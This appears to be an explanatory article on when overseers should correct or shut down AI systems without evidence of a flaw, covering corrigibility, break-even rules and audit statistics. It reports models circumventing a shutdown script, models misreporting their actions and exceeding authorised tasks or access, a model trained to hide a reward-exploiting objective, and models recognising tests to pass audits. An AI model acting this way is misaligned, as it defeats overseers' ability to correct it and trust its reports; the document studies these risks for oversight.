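# Correcting AI systems without evidence of a flaw: costs and decision rules

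## What does it mean to correct an AI system when nobody has found anything wrong?

Correcting an AI system means changing, restricting or stopping it because it has, or may have, a flaw. A flaw is a defect in the system's goals or behaviour that could cause serious harm. The system's overseers, who may be its developer, an auditor or a regulator, are entitled to correct it. They usually do so after finding evidence of a flaw, such as a failed test or an alarming user report. But a flaw can get past every test, so overseers who suspect one may correct the system without evidence that this particular system is defective. Such a precautionary correction takes time and money and makes the system less useful, even when there was nothing to fix.

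### Where overseers can step in

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which produce text, computer code or commands to other software. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over weeks or months until the model can predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. In further training, people or automated graders score the model's answers and actions, and the procedure shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. This teaches the model to answer questions or, as an "agent", to carry out long tasks with software tools. Developers then deploy the model by releasing it to users, often through an interface that lets other companies build it into their own products. Nobody writes the model's dispositions by hand, so training can produce a disposition that nobody intended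 and that nobody can find by reading code.

Overseers have different options at each stage. Before pretraining, they can delay the run. During training, they can halt it, change the data or the scoring, and train again. They can hold back a finished model. Once people are using it, they can retrain it, roll it back (put an earlier version in its place), restrict it, or withdraw it.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts restrictions on AI models into limits on who may use a model, how often, with which features and for which purposes, with shutdown as the most severe option. A developer can cap the number of prompts per hour, filter the outputs, cut off web browsing, or bar the model from uses where a failure would be dangerous. Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it. These measures work only while the developer controls access, and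 they are largely unenforceable once the weights are public, as with open-source models. According to the paper, further training may also steer a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability.

These tools can be blunt in practice. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier (a program that screens a model's inputs or outputs) to block a known method of getting round the safeguards.

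Overseers also need the authority and the means to act. Perez had two language models code incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 he retained. That figure is rough because the coding was done by machine. Where a stop was possible and nobody made it, either the legal power or the technical capacity to stop the system was missing, even though harm had already occurred.

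### Corrigibility

A capable enough system might interfere with attempts to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) names the disposition that overseers would want instead. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they are broken. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

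The worry behind the definition is that goal-directed agents lack this disposition by default. Suppose an agent that maximises some measure of success, U, learns that its programmers meant to give it a different measure. Letting them replace U is a bad outcome as measured by U, so the agent has a reason to prevent it.

Soares and colleagues studied a small version of the problem. An agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Its utility function combines two others: N, the programmers' first attempt at stating their goals, which applies if nobody presses the button, and S, which rewards shutting down and applies if somebody does. If S pays too little, the agent will accept a cost to keep the button unpressed. If S pays too much, the agent will accept a cost to get it pressed, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm the programmers. An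 obvious repair is to make the agent indifferent, by adding to S a term that depends on the agent's first action, a:

f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

E is the expected value. With this term, the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. It shuts down when told to, and it will not sacrifice any N to change the odds of a press.

The repair fails in two other ways. The agent will not make even a small sacrifice to ensure that machinery it builds also obeys the shutdown command. It also has an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 to the agent. Building a small arm that presses the agent's own button on tails is worth 10, because the button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the correcting term gives the agent the same amount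 when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

Researchers disagree about how far current models resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that the next request would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but left it at 72 percent for Grok 4. A DeepMind team eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that this is weak support for claims about catastrophe, since the task involved no serious harm and most of the problem was with one model.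 He adds that the technical remedies carry a high safety tax, meaning performance given up to make a system safer.

### The gap that corrigibility leaves

Even if the shutdown problem were completely solved, overseers would still have to decide when to shut a system down. The model in *Corrigibility* does not cover that decision. It takes the probability that the shutdown button is pressed as given for each action, and it requires the agent to maximise a function N until someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues themselves call N "potentially flawed", but a perfectly corrigible agent with a bad N keeps maximising it until somebody sees a reason to intervene. The paper also assumes that correction follows the discovery of a flaw when it describes today's systems as correctable because programmers can stop and modify them "when a bug is discovered".

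A corrigible system does not deceive its programmers, which helps them find flaws, but it cannot report a defect that it does not recognise. Soares and colleagues wrote that they would ideally like a system that understands it might be flawed, but that nobody was close to formalising this.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive gives a practical version of the same condition (Amodei, 2026). He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back "when something looks wrong". A system that never resists correction is no safer if the people who could correct it see nothing wrong.

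Overseers who have found no flaw in a system can look for more evidence or act on what they have. Looking further is more attractive, because good detection leaves sound systems alone, but O'Brien and colleagues listed several limits to it in 2023. Testing tools were immature, and the range of uses was too wide to cover. Some dangers arise only when a model interacts with other systems or hostile users outside the laboratory, and others take time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Tools have improved since, but all of these limits remain, so a system that passes its tests may still have a flaw, and overseers must decide what to do about that risk.

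### Evidence about a system and evidence about its kind

A precautionary correction is based on how often similar systems turn out to have flaws, taking into account any reassurance from audits of the system itself. For example, overseers might correct a new model that has passed its tests because tests caught several earlier models, built by similar methods, lying. An evidence-triggered correction follows a finding about the system itself that makes it more likely to be flawed than similar systems, such as a test that catches it lying about what it has done.

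OpenAI's decision on 28 September 2026 to shelve the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model is a clear case of a correction prompted by evidence. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that internal tests had shown more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Jain also said that OpenAI had to weigh the unauthorised behaviour against an improvement, since the new model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult.

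The findings came from tests of this model, run to decide whether to release it. They do not strictly prove a flaw, because neither Rai nor CBS News gives failure rates, and a model can miss a developer's standard without being likely to cause serious harm. But they gave OpenAI a specific reason to stop. If the tests had missed the same dispositions, the model would have been just as dangerous, and only a precautionary correction could have kept it from users.

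Days earlier OpenAI had made a correction that is harder to classify. On 20 September an agent in training that should have had no internet access reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Stopping that run was evidence-triggered, but OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models generally, and GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in the incident. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) links the pause to a wider set of disclosures, including agents that accessed government websites without authorisation. On either account, the evidence for pausing the models that had not misbehaved came from the behaviour of related models.

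The two types of correction differ by degree. A related system's failure is stronger evidence about a given system when the two have more in common. Two models from the same pretraining run may well share a defect that entered there. Two models from one developer share methods and probably some data, and models from rival companies share less. Evidence about the system itself also varies in strength. In the Fable and Mythos episode, the US government pointed to a demonstrated way of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Both sides had the same finding but disagreed about whether it justified a stop. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run in November 2026 is far towards the precautionary end, since the company said no incident had prompted it, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model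 to January*.

The idea of correcting an AI system on suspicion is older than these cases. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to make it easier for developers to impose corrections "as a precaution", and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) described corrections as answers to "potential or observed" dangerous behaviour. Yet when O'Brien and colleagues worked through two examples, reimposing a cap on prompts and pulling a model from the market, both began with an incident. A precautionary correction has no incident to prompt it, and so no obvious rule for when to act.

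### What the decision needs

Perez uses the red stop button beside an escalator to illustrate two mistakes. The first is failing to press it when someone is in danger. In February 2026, riders passed a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the button. The second is pressing it without cause, which can also injure riders. For an AI system, the corresponding mistakes are leaving a flaw in place and correcting a system that has no flaw. Without evidence about the particular system, overseers cannot tell which mistake they are risking.

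People deciding whether to correct an AI system can weigh the expected benefit of a correction against its cost even when nobody has found a flaw. They need to estimate the probability that the system has a flaw, which a failed test raises and a clean audit lowers, and the harm the flaw would do if left uncorrected. They also need the removal rate, the probability that the correction removes a flaw that is present. This is easy to overlook because the word "correction" suggests success, but a delay removes nothing if nobody uses it to improve the next model, and a rollback doesn't help if the earlier version has the same defect. Finally, they need the cost of the correction to the developer and its users, which is incurred whether or not there was a flaw. The harm, removal rate and cost determine the break-even probability, the chance of a flaw at which a correction's expected benefit equals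 its expected cost.

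## When does correcting an unseen flaw beat leaving the system alone?

Let p be the chance that a system has a flaw, H the harm the flaw does if nobody removes it, e the removal rate, C the cost of the correction, and g the chance that the correction introduces a new, equally harmful flaw.

### Deriving the rule

If overseers leave the system alone, their expected loss is p·H. If they correct it, they pay C for certain. A flaw is present and survives the correction with probability p·(1 − e), and a new flaw appears with probability g. Correcting is therefore better when

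p·H > C + p·(1 − e)·H + g·H

Subtracting p·(1 − e)·H from both sides leaves the basic rule:

p·e·H > C + g·H

On the left is the harm that overseers can expect the correction to prevent. On the right are its price and the harm that they can expect it to cause. Dividing both sides by e·H gives the break-even probability:

break-even p = (C + g·H) / (e·H) = C/(e·H) + g/e

This rule assumes that overseers care only about averages, so a certain loss of $1 million counts the same as a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million. It also assumes that they can measure every harm and expense in the same unit, and that they choose once between correcting now and never correcting, which leaves out the value of what they might learn by waiting. Finally, they need figures for p and e, and e is hard to estimate when nobody knows what the correction is supposed to remove.

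### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer's model has passed its tests, but its overseers are considering retraining it. They estimate a 5 percent chance that it has a flaw, which would do $20 billion in harm. Retraining would cost $200 million, remove an existing flaw half the time (e = 0.5), and have a 0.5 percent chance of introducing a new one.

The expected benefit of retraining is 0.05 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $500 million. Retraining costs $200 million, and the expected harm from new flaws is 0.005 × $20 billion, or $100 million. The expected net benefit is therefore $200 million, and the break-even probability is 3 percent.

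If overseers leave 100 such systems alone, five have flaws that together do $100 billion of harm. Retraining all 100 costs $20 billion. On average, two and a half of the old flaws survive and do $50 billion of harm, and half a new flaw appears and does $10 billion more. The total is $80 billion, which is $20 billion less than the harm from leaving the systems alone. Precautionary correction can therefore be right on average even though nearly every correction achieves nothing. Here, 95 of the 100 corrections are unneeded, and those alone cost $19 billion.

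The table shows what happens to the net benefit and the break-even probability when one input changes and the others stay fixed.

| Input (starting value) | If halved | If doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw, p (5%) | −$50 million; 3% | +$700 million; 3% |
| Removal rate, e (0.5) | −$50 million; 6% | +$700 million; 1.5% |
| Harm, H ($20 billion) | $0; 5% | +$600 million; 2% |
| Cost, C ($200 million) | +$300 million; 2% | $0; 5% |
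| Chance of a new flaw, g (0.5%) | +$250 million; 2.5% | +$100 million; 4% |

The chance of a flaw, p, and the removal rate affect the net benefit most, and by equal amounts, because the rule multiplies them together. The removal rate also affects the break-even probability most. But the removal rate cannot exceed 1, so in this example it can at most double, whereas reasonable people could disagree tenfold about p or the harm, H. Retraining loses $250 million on average at p = 0.5 percent and gains $4.7 billion at p = 50 percent. A developer can probably estimate its own costs much more closely than p or H, so most real disputes will be about how likely a flaw is and how much harm it would do.

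Overseers who distrust their estimates can ask how wrong each one would have to be to change the decision. In the example, retraining is no longer worthwhile if p falls below 3 percent, if e falls below 0.3, if H falls below $10 billion, if C rises above $400 million or if g rises above 1.5 percent. This question is often easier to answer, since overseers who cannot say whether p is 4 or 8 percent may still be confident that it is above 3. RAND, a US policy research institute, took a similar approach to AI risk in general in an October 2025 report, which explores what must be true for the benefits of different kinds of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs.

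### Degrees of misalignment

The rule sorts systems into flawed and sound, but goals can differ by degrees, and a system whose goals differ somewhat from its overseers' may still be worth using. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a person (the "principal") should hand decisions to an agent whose beliefs and values she is unsure about. Overseers make this choice when they leave an AI system in place.

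The model includes three properties of the agent: how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its "reach" (the range of options and problems open to it). The principal and the agent each choose whatever has the highest expected utility and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. The principal assigns a probability to each way the agent might behave.

Suppose first that she must be willing to delegate every possible decision to the agent. If the agent shares her values, she must have total trust in it, which means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must also expect it to be at least t. If the agent's values may differ from hers, the requirement is stricter. On learning what the agent believes and wants, she must come to share its preferences between any two acts, which is close to perfect alignment.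 The proof assumes that the range of possible acts is rich and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. The principal compares how well she would do with how well the agent would do, averaged over the problems each is likely to meet. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box whose contents are equally likely to be worth −5, 3 or 8 to her, or leave it shut for 0. On her own she always opens it and averages 2. Bob is better informed because he can rule out one of the two wrong values before choosing. But he values every opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a bad box and sometimes leaves a good one shut.

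Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should not delegate to Bob. The score they report for Bob doesn't match their table of the twelve possible cases, but the payoffs in that table support their conclusion, since Alice averages about 1.92 when Bob decides.

In the same example, if Bob had Alice's values and the same extra information, she would average about 2.33 by delegating to him. If she is unsure whether he shares her values, she should delegate as long as the chance that he is misaligned is below 80 percent. The threshold is this high because a misaligned Bob leaves her only 0.08 worse off than deciding alone. If a misaligned Bob instead lost her 100 on average, the threshold would fall to about 0.3 percent. An aligned Bob is equally useful in both cases, so the threshold falls only because a misaligned Bob could do more harm.

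Reach can outweigh misalignment too. In another example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, but he can open two good boxes that she cannot. She averages about 0.67 per box and he averages 1.9, so she would gain by delegating even if he charged her a small fee. She should even delegate to an agent that wants to hurt her, provided that its worst option is better for her than her own best one. But reach can also make things much worse, because it may include terrible options.

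This makes restricting a system a more attractive correction for overseers, who do not have to choose between trusting it with everything and withdrawing it. Even if they could never trust it with every decision, it may be worth keeping for a narrow set of tasks where its accuracy is useful and its errors do little harm.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neither people nor neural networks reason like their idealised agents, and they offer the results as a benchmark. Their numerical method also covers only yes-or-no gambles. They suggest that a principal could learn by trial which agent serves her better, but warn that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Someone deciding about a possible catastrophe therefore still has to start with a probability.

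### Restricting a system whose goals nobody can check

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models a designer who may hand decisions to an AI that is either fully aligned, and maximises the designer's payoff, or fully misaligned, and minimises it. The designer cannot find out which, and does not estimate the probability of either. Instead, the designer judges each arrangement by its best and worst possible results, giving a weight η to the worst and 1 − η to the best. A more cautious designer has a higher η.

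The running example is medical treatment. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group of patients would benefit but not which patients would. The AI can work that out from further data, such as scans or genetic markers. The designer has two safeguards. The first fixes the share of each group that receives treatment and leaves the AI to pick the patients. The second limits how much the data can reveal about whether a patient would benefit.

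In a group where treatment would help 4 patients in 9, the designer's best choice without the AI is to treat nobody, for a payoff of 0. Suppose the designer instead gives the AI unlimited data and lets it choose 4/9 of the group to treat. An aligned AI treats exactly the patients who benefit, for a payoff of 4/9. A misaligned AI treats only patients who do not benefit, for a payoff of −4/9. A designer who puts weight η = 5/8 on the misaligned case values this option at −1/9, so ignoring the AI is better.

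The designer can improve on both choices by limiting both the data and the treatment rate. Suppose the data never allow the AI to identify patients whose chance of benefiting is below 1/3, and it may treat only 1/6 of the group. An aligned AI still treats only patients who benefit and earns 1/6. At least a third of the patients a misaligned AI treats will also benefit, so it earns −1/18. The same designer values this at 1/36, which is better than shutting the AI out. Fudenberg and Liang show that no other limits are better for a designer this cautious.

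Under these limits, the designer gives up five-eighths of the gain from an aligned AI but avoids seven-eighths of the loss from a misaligned one. Designers should then use the AI if η is below 3/4, rather than only if it is below 1/2, as with unlimited data.

Fudenberg and Liang prove that, with unlimited data, limiting only the treatment rate means every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case, whatever rates the designer sets. A lower rate reduces exposure to a misaligned AI but gives up benefits in the same proportion. The cap on prompts per hour that O'Brien and colleagues include among their deployment corrections has a similar weakness if a flawed model does harm in proportion to its use. Limits work better when they hamper harmful uses more than beneficial ones. In the medical case, when most patients would not benefit, the designer should let the AI see data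 that identify clear beneficiaries and limit data that single out the patients treatment would harm. When most patients would benefit, the designer should do the reverse.

Fudenberg and Liang also work out where to withdraw the AI first. Suppose treatment helps 4 in 9 patients aged 18 to 39, 7 in 10 aged 40 to 75 and 1 in 10 over 75. As designers become more cautious, they should withdraw the AI from the oldest group first, then the middle group, then the youngest. The farther a group's success rate is from one half, the break-even point between treating everyone and treating nobody, the sooner the group should lose the AI. The designer can do little to protect the oldest patients, because no limit on the data can guarantee that treated patients do better than the group's average of 1 in 10. If a wrong treatment did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, the break-even point would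 move from one half to nine-tenths.

The assumptions are strong. The analysis treats the AI as wholly aligned or wholly misaligned and assumes that it knows exactly how the data relate to each patient's outcome. In the worst case considered, the unknown facts about patients are also as unfavourable as they could be. This probably exaggerates the danger from a system with a partial defect. The analysis also assumes that the designer can set any limit on what the data reveal. That may be realistic for a fixed set of medical measurements, but it is much harder to see how overseers could do it for a general-purpose model that reads free text. Finally, the designer decides only once. In a longer interaction the designer could learn from results, though an early trial that exposes a misaligned AI may do harm.

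The weight η describes how much a designer cares about the worst case, not the chance of a flaw, p, so two designers with the same evidence may set it differently. Using η avoids estimating p, but overseers must then defend their degree of caution. Other rules for unknown probabilities have the same problem.

### If the harm is vast

The break-even rule faces a serious objection when H is extremely large. If a flaw could kill most of humanity, p·e·H exceeds any ordinary C for almost any p above zero. Anyone who admits that a flaw is possible would then seem to have to accept every proposed correction, however large C is and however little evidence there is.

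One reply is that even the worst loss has a finite value. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at about $10 million, as US policymakers do. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If the risk is spread over the next two decades, spending 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's annual output) each year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. His calculation places no value on future generations.

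Even with sums this large, some corrections are not worth making. Stanford GSB (2026) reports that Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the size and timing of the risk and the effectiveness of countermeasures. The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8 percent of GDP, but in about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the countermeasures did not work. Likewise, a correction with a removal rate of zero is not worth making, however large H is. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* discloses that Jones went on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic after writing the paper.

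The bound constrains expensive corrections much more than cheap ones. In a country of 100 million people, Jones's value of a life puts the loss of everyone at $1 quadrillion. A correction costing $100 billion would then have to lower the chance of that loss by at least one in ten thousand, which is a demanding test for a correction that targets no known flaw. But a correction costing $200 million that removed the flaw half the time, and never introduced a new one, would be worth its cost if the chance of a flaw were above one in 2.5 million, and nobody can estimate a probability that small. The bound also depends on a disputed moral judgement, because anyone who counts future generations will set H far higher.

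A better reply is that the objection rests on an unstated assumption that corrections cannot backfire. If a correction can introduce a flaw as bad as the one it targets, a larger H raises both the expected benefit and the expected harm of correcting. As H grows, the term C/(e·H) in the break-even probability shrinks towards zero, but g/e does not change. In the worked example, g/e is 1 percent. If the chance of a flaw is below that, retraining makes a catastrophe more likely, and no value of H can justify it.

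Some corrections probably carry very little risk of creating a new flaw, such as restricting a system's uses without altering its weights. The objection has more force for these corrections, but overseers usually have more than one correction to choose from. Suppose the overseers in the example could also restrict the model, at a cost of $50 million, with a removal rate of 0.3 (counting a flaw that can no longer do harm as removed) and no chance of a new flaw. At the original stakes of $20 billion, the restriction has a net benefit of $250 million, against $200 million for retraining. If the stakes are vast, the costs hardly matter, and the overseers should choose whichever correction lowers the chance of a flaw more. Retraining lowers it by 0.5p − 0.5 percentage points and restriction by 0.3p, with p in percent, so retraining is better only when p is above 2.5 percent. Even with unlimited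 stakes, then, the overseers need to know roughly how likely a flaw is.

Overseers can also favour corrections that will still look reasonable if the danger turns out to be small. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, apply this test to proposals for managing AI systems that automate AI research. They want any intervention to impose little burden, or be clearly beneficial, even if the risk proves unlikely. It should also target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and avoid putting more cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage. They are unsure whether the benefits of deliberately slowing AI development outweigh the downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly. These criteria give no estimate of p, but they rule out the burdensome corrections that the objection seems to justify.

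Many of the harms are far less severe than extinction. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) describes a world of recurring AI accidents, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are a normal part of operating complex technological systems. He measures success by net benefit, the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, and argues that well-prepared firms and countries could overtake those that developed the most advanced systems first. For harms of this size, overseers can use the break-even rule as it stands, and the cost of the correction matters as much as the harm it might prevent.

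## How much does a clean audit lower the chance of a flaw?

The overseers in the worked example put the chance of a flaw at 5 percent, and retraining was worthwhile at anything above 3 percent. Suppose that before retraining the model they hire auditors, who find no flaws. The chance of a flaw is now lower than 5 percent, by an amount that depends on the audit's detection rate, d, the probability that the auditors find a flaw if there is one.

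### Bayes' rule on the worked example

Suppose for now that the auditors never raise a false alarm. Of 1,000 systems like this one, 50 have a flaw. If the detection rate is 70 percent, the auditors find 35 of the flaws and miss 15. The other 965 systems get clean audits, so the chance of a flaw after a clean audit is 15 in 965, or about 1.6 percent. Retraining would then lose $145 million on average, so the overseers should leave the model alone. If the detection rate is only 30 percent, the auditors miss 35 flaws, and the chance of a flaw after a clean audit is 35 in 985, or about 3.6 percent. Retraining would still gain $55 million on average.

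Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the result for any p and d:

chance of a flaw after a clean audit = p·(1 − d) / (p·(1 − d) + 1 − p)

A clean audit multiplies the odds of a flaw, p/(1 − p), by 1 − d, where d is the detection rate. Lowering the chance of a flaw from 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) to the break-even chance of 3 percent (odds of 3 to 97) means multiplying the odds by 0.59, which takes a detection rate of about 41 percent. If the detection rate is higher than that, a clean audit is enough reason to cancel the retraining; otherwise, the overseers should still retrain.

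The detection rate they need rises quickly with the chance they started from.

| Chance of a flaw before the audit | Detection rate above which a clean audit rules out retraining |
|---|---|
| 4% | 26% |
| 5% | 41% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 88% |
| 50% | 97% |

The overseers' 5 percent estimate already accounts for the tests the model has passed. Those tests missed any flaw that is still present, so auditors who use the same methods will probably miss it too. The relevant detection rate is the rate for flaws that earlier tests missed, which may be much lower than the rate for flaws in general.

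A low false-alarm rate has little effect on the result. If auditors flag a sound system with probability f, a clean audit multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − d)/(1 − f). With a detection rate d of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate f of 10 percent, the chance of a flaw falls to 1.7 percent, compared with 1.6 percent if there were no false alarms. A clean result loses its value only as f gets close to d, because auditors are then nearly as likely to pass a flawed system as a sound one.

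### What a run of tests without a failure is worth

Many audits consist largely of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour and count how often they succeed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a result of zero harmful outputs should change anyone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model produces a harmful output at a worrying rate, p_u. Under the other, it does so at an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u because safety reports often claim a reduction of that size. If testers try n independent prompts and see no harm, the odds of the worrying hypothesis change by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

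Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_u/2)]ⁿ

This factor plays the same role as 1 − d. A value of 1 means the test provided no information, and a value near 0 means the worrying hypothesis is almost ruled out.

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table applies Kaur's ratios for a clean run of 520 prompts to the worked example. Here a model with the worrying rate counts as flawed, and the chance of a flaw before the audit is 5 percent.

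| Worrying harm rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a flaw after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 4.9% |

The same clean audit is strong evidence against a common harm but almost none against a rare one. Kaur estimates that a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 percent chance of passing all 520. Rare harms still matter, because a model that does harm once in 10,000 prompts and answers a million prompts a day would produce about 100 harmful outputs daily.

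These figures depend on how often a sound model is assumed to produce the harm. If it never did, and a flawed model did so 1 time in 1,000, a clean run would multiply the odds of a flaw by 0.59 rather than 0.77. That would leave the overseers almost exactly at their 3 percent break-even point. A flaw is easier to rule out when sound models never produce the harm than when they produce it half as often as flawed ones.

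Kaur also works out how strong the evidence of safety must be before deployment. Let L be how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay unnecessarily. Overseers should deploy once the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1/L, so the likelihood ratio must be no higher than 1/(L × starting odds). If L is 100 and the starting odds are even, the ratio must be 0.01 or less. A clean run must then include at least 915 prompts if the worrying rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100 items.

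Even odds of a flaw are a pessimistic starting assumption. If the starting chance is 5 percent and a miss is still 100 times worse than an unneeded correction, the three requirements fall to about 330, 3,300 and 33,000 prompts.

This is the break-even rule in another form. In the worked example, retraining a flawed model gains $9.7 billion on average and retraining a sound one loses $300 million, so L is about 32. The break-even odds of a flaw are therefore 1 to 32, or about 3 percent. The overseers could then cancel the retraining after about 110, 1,060 or 10,600 clean prompts, depending on the harm rate. Kaur's version has no separate term for the removal rate, because it compares deploying with not deploying and assumes that a model kept off the market does no harm. L has to be smaller for a correction that might fail.

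These sample sizes all assume independent prompts, but test writers produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse others from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, Kaur finds that a test's effective size is only about 29 percent of its nominal size, so 520 prompts would count for roughly 150. The prompts also have to resemble those the model will receive in use. If a flaw appears only in situations that the test leaves out, adding more prompts of the same kind won't expose it. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.

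Using better testers is a more efficient way to strengthen the evidence from a clean audit than running longer tests. Suppose an adaptive expert team would provoke harm from 90 percent of flawed models and 10 percent of sound ones. If that team tries once and fails, the odds of a flaw are multiplied by 0.11. Achieving the same reduction with a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team could provoke harm from 85 percent of sound models too, the factor would be only 0.67. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. To measure how often they can provoke harm from flawed models, testers need a model that they know has the flaw. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedures succeed against them.

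### Audits of models with a planted flaw

In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team planted a flaw in a language model and other teams searched for it. The first team trained the model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. The auditing teams, who did not know the objective, could test the model's behaviour, examine its internal workings and analyse its training data. Several teams identified both the objective and the particular biases. Their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

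The detection rate therefore depends on what the auditors are allowed to see. A clean report from the team that failed would have been very weak evidence that the model had no flaw, much weaker than one from a team with the training data. Overseers who receive a clean audit should ask what the auditors had access to before asking how long they spent.

The experiment does not give a percentage for the formula, because a few teams examined one model with one kind of flaw. It is also unclear whether a planted flaw is easier or harder to find than an accidental one. Training the model to keep quiet about the flaw probably made it harder to find, but the first team planted the objective through the training data, which left a trail for the auditors to follow. A defect that emerged from millions of small adjustments might leave no such trail, and even auditors with full access could miss it.

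A search can also miss cases because some of the relevant records were never collected. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The AI agents that gathered the transcripts overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

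The first scan's detection rate was at most three out of four, because the count includes only the incidents that somebody eventually found. It missed the fourth because the searchers had not looked in the right place, not because a model had hidden its tracks. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a filter to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is much better evidence than the first scan, though it still depends on the filter and on a model from the same family as the models being examined.

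### Models that recognise a test

O'Brien and colleagues warned that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Test scenarios do often contain implausible details, and models learn from text about how people test them. Recognising a test does not change a sound model's results, since it would have behaved well anyway. It only lowers the rate at which audits detect flawed models, and overseers cannot tell from the results that this has happened.

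In the worked example, suppose an audit would find 70 percent of flaws if models could not recognise it, but a flawed model recognises and passes half of the audits that would otherwise have caught it. The detection rate falls to 35 percent, so the chance of a flaw after a clean audit is 3.3 percent rather than 1.6 percent. That is high enough to make retraining worthwhile again.

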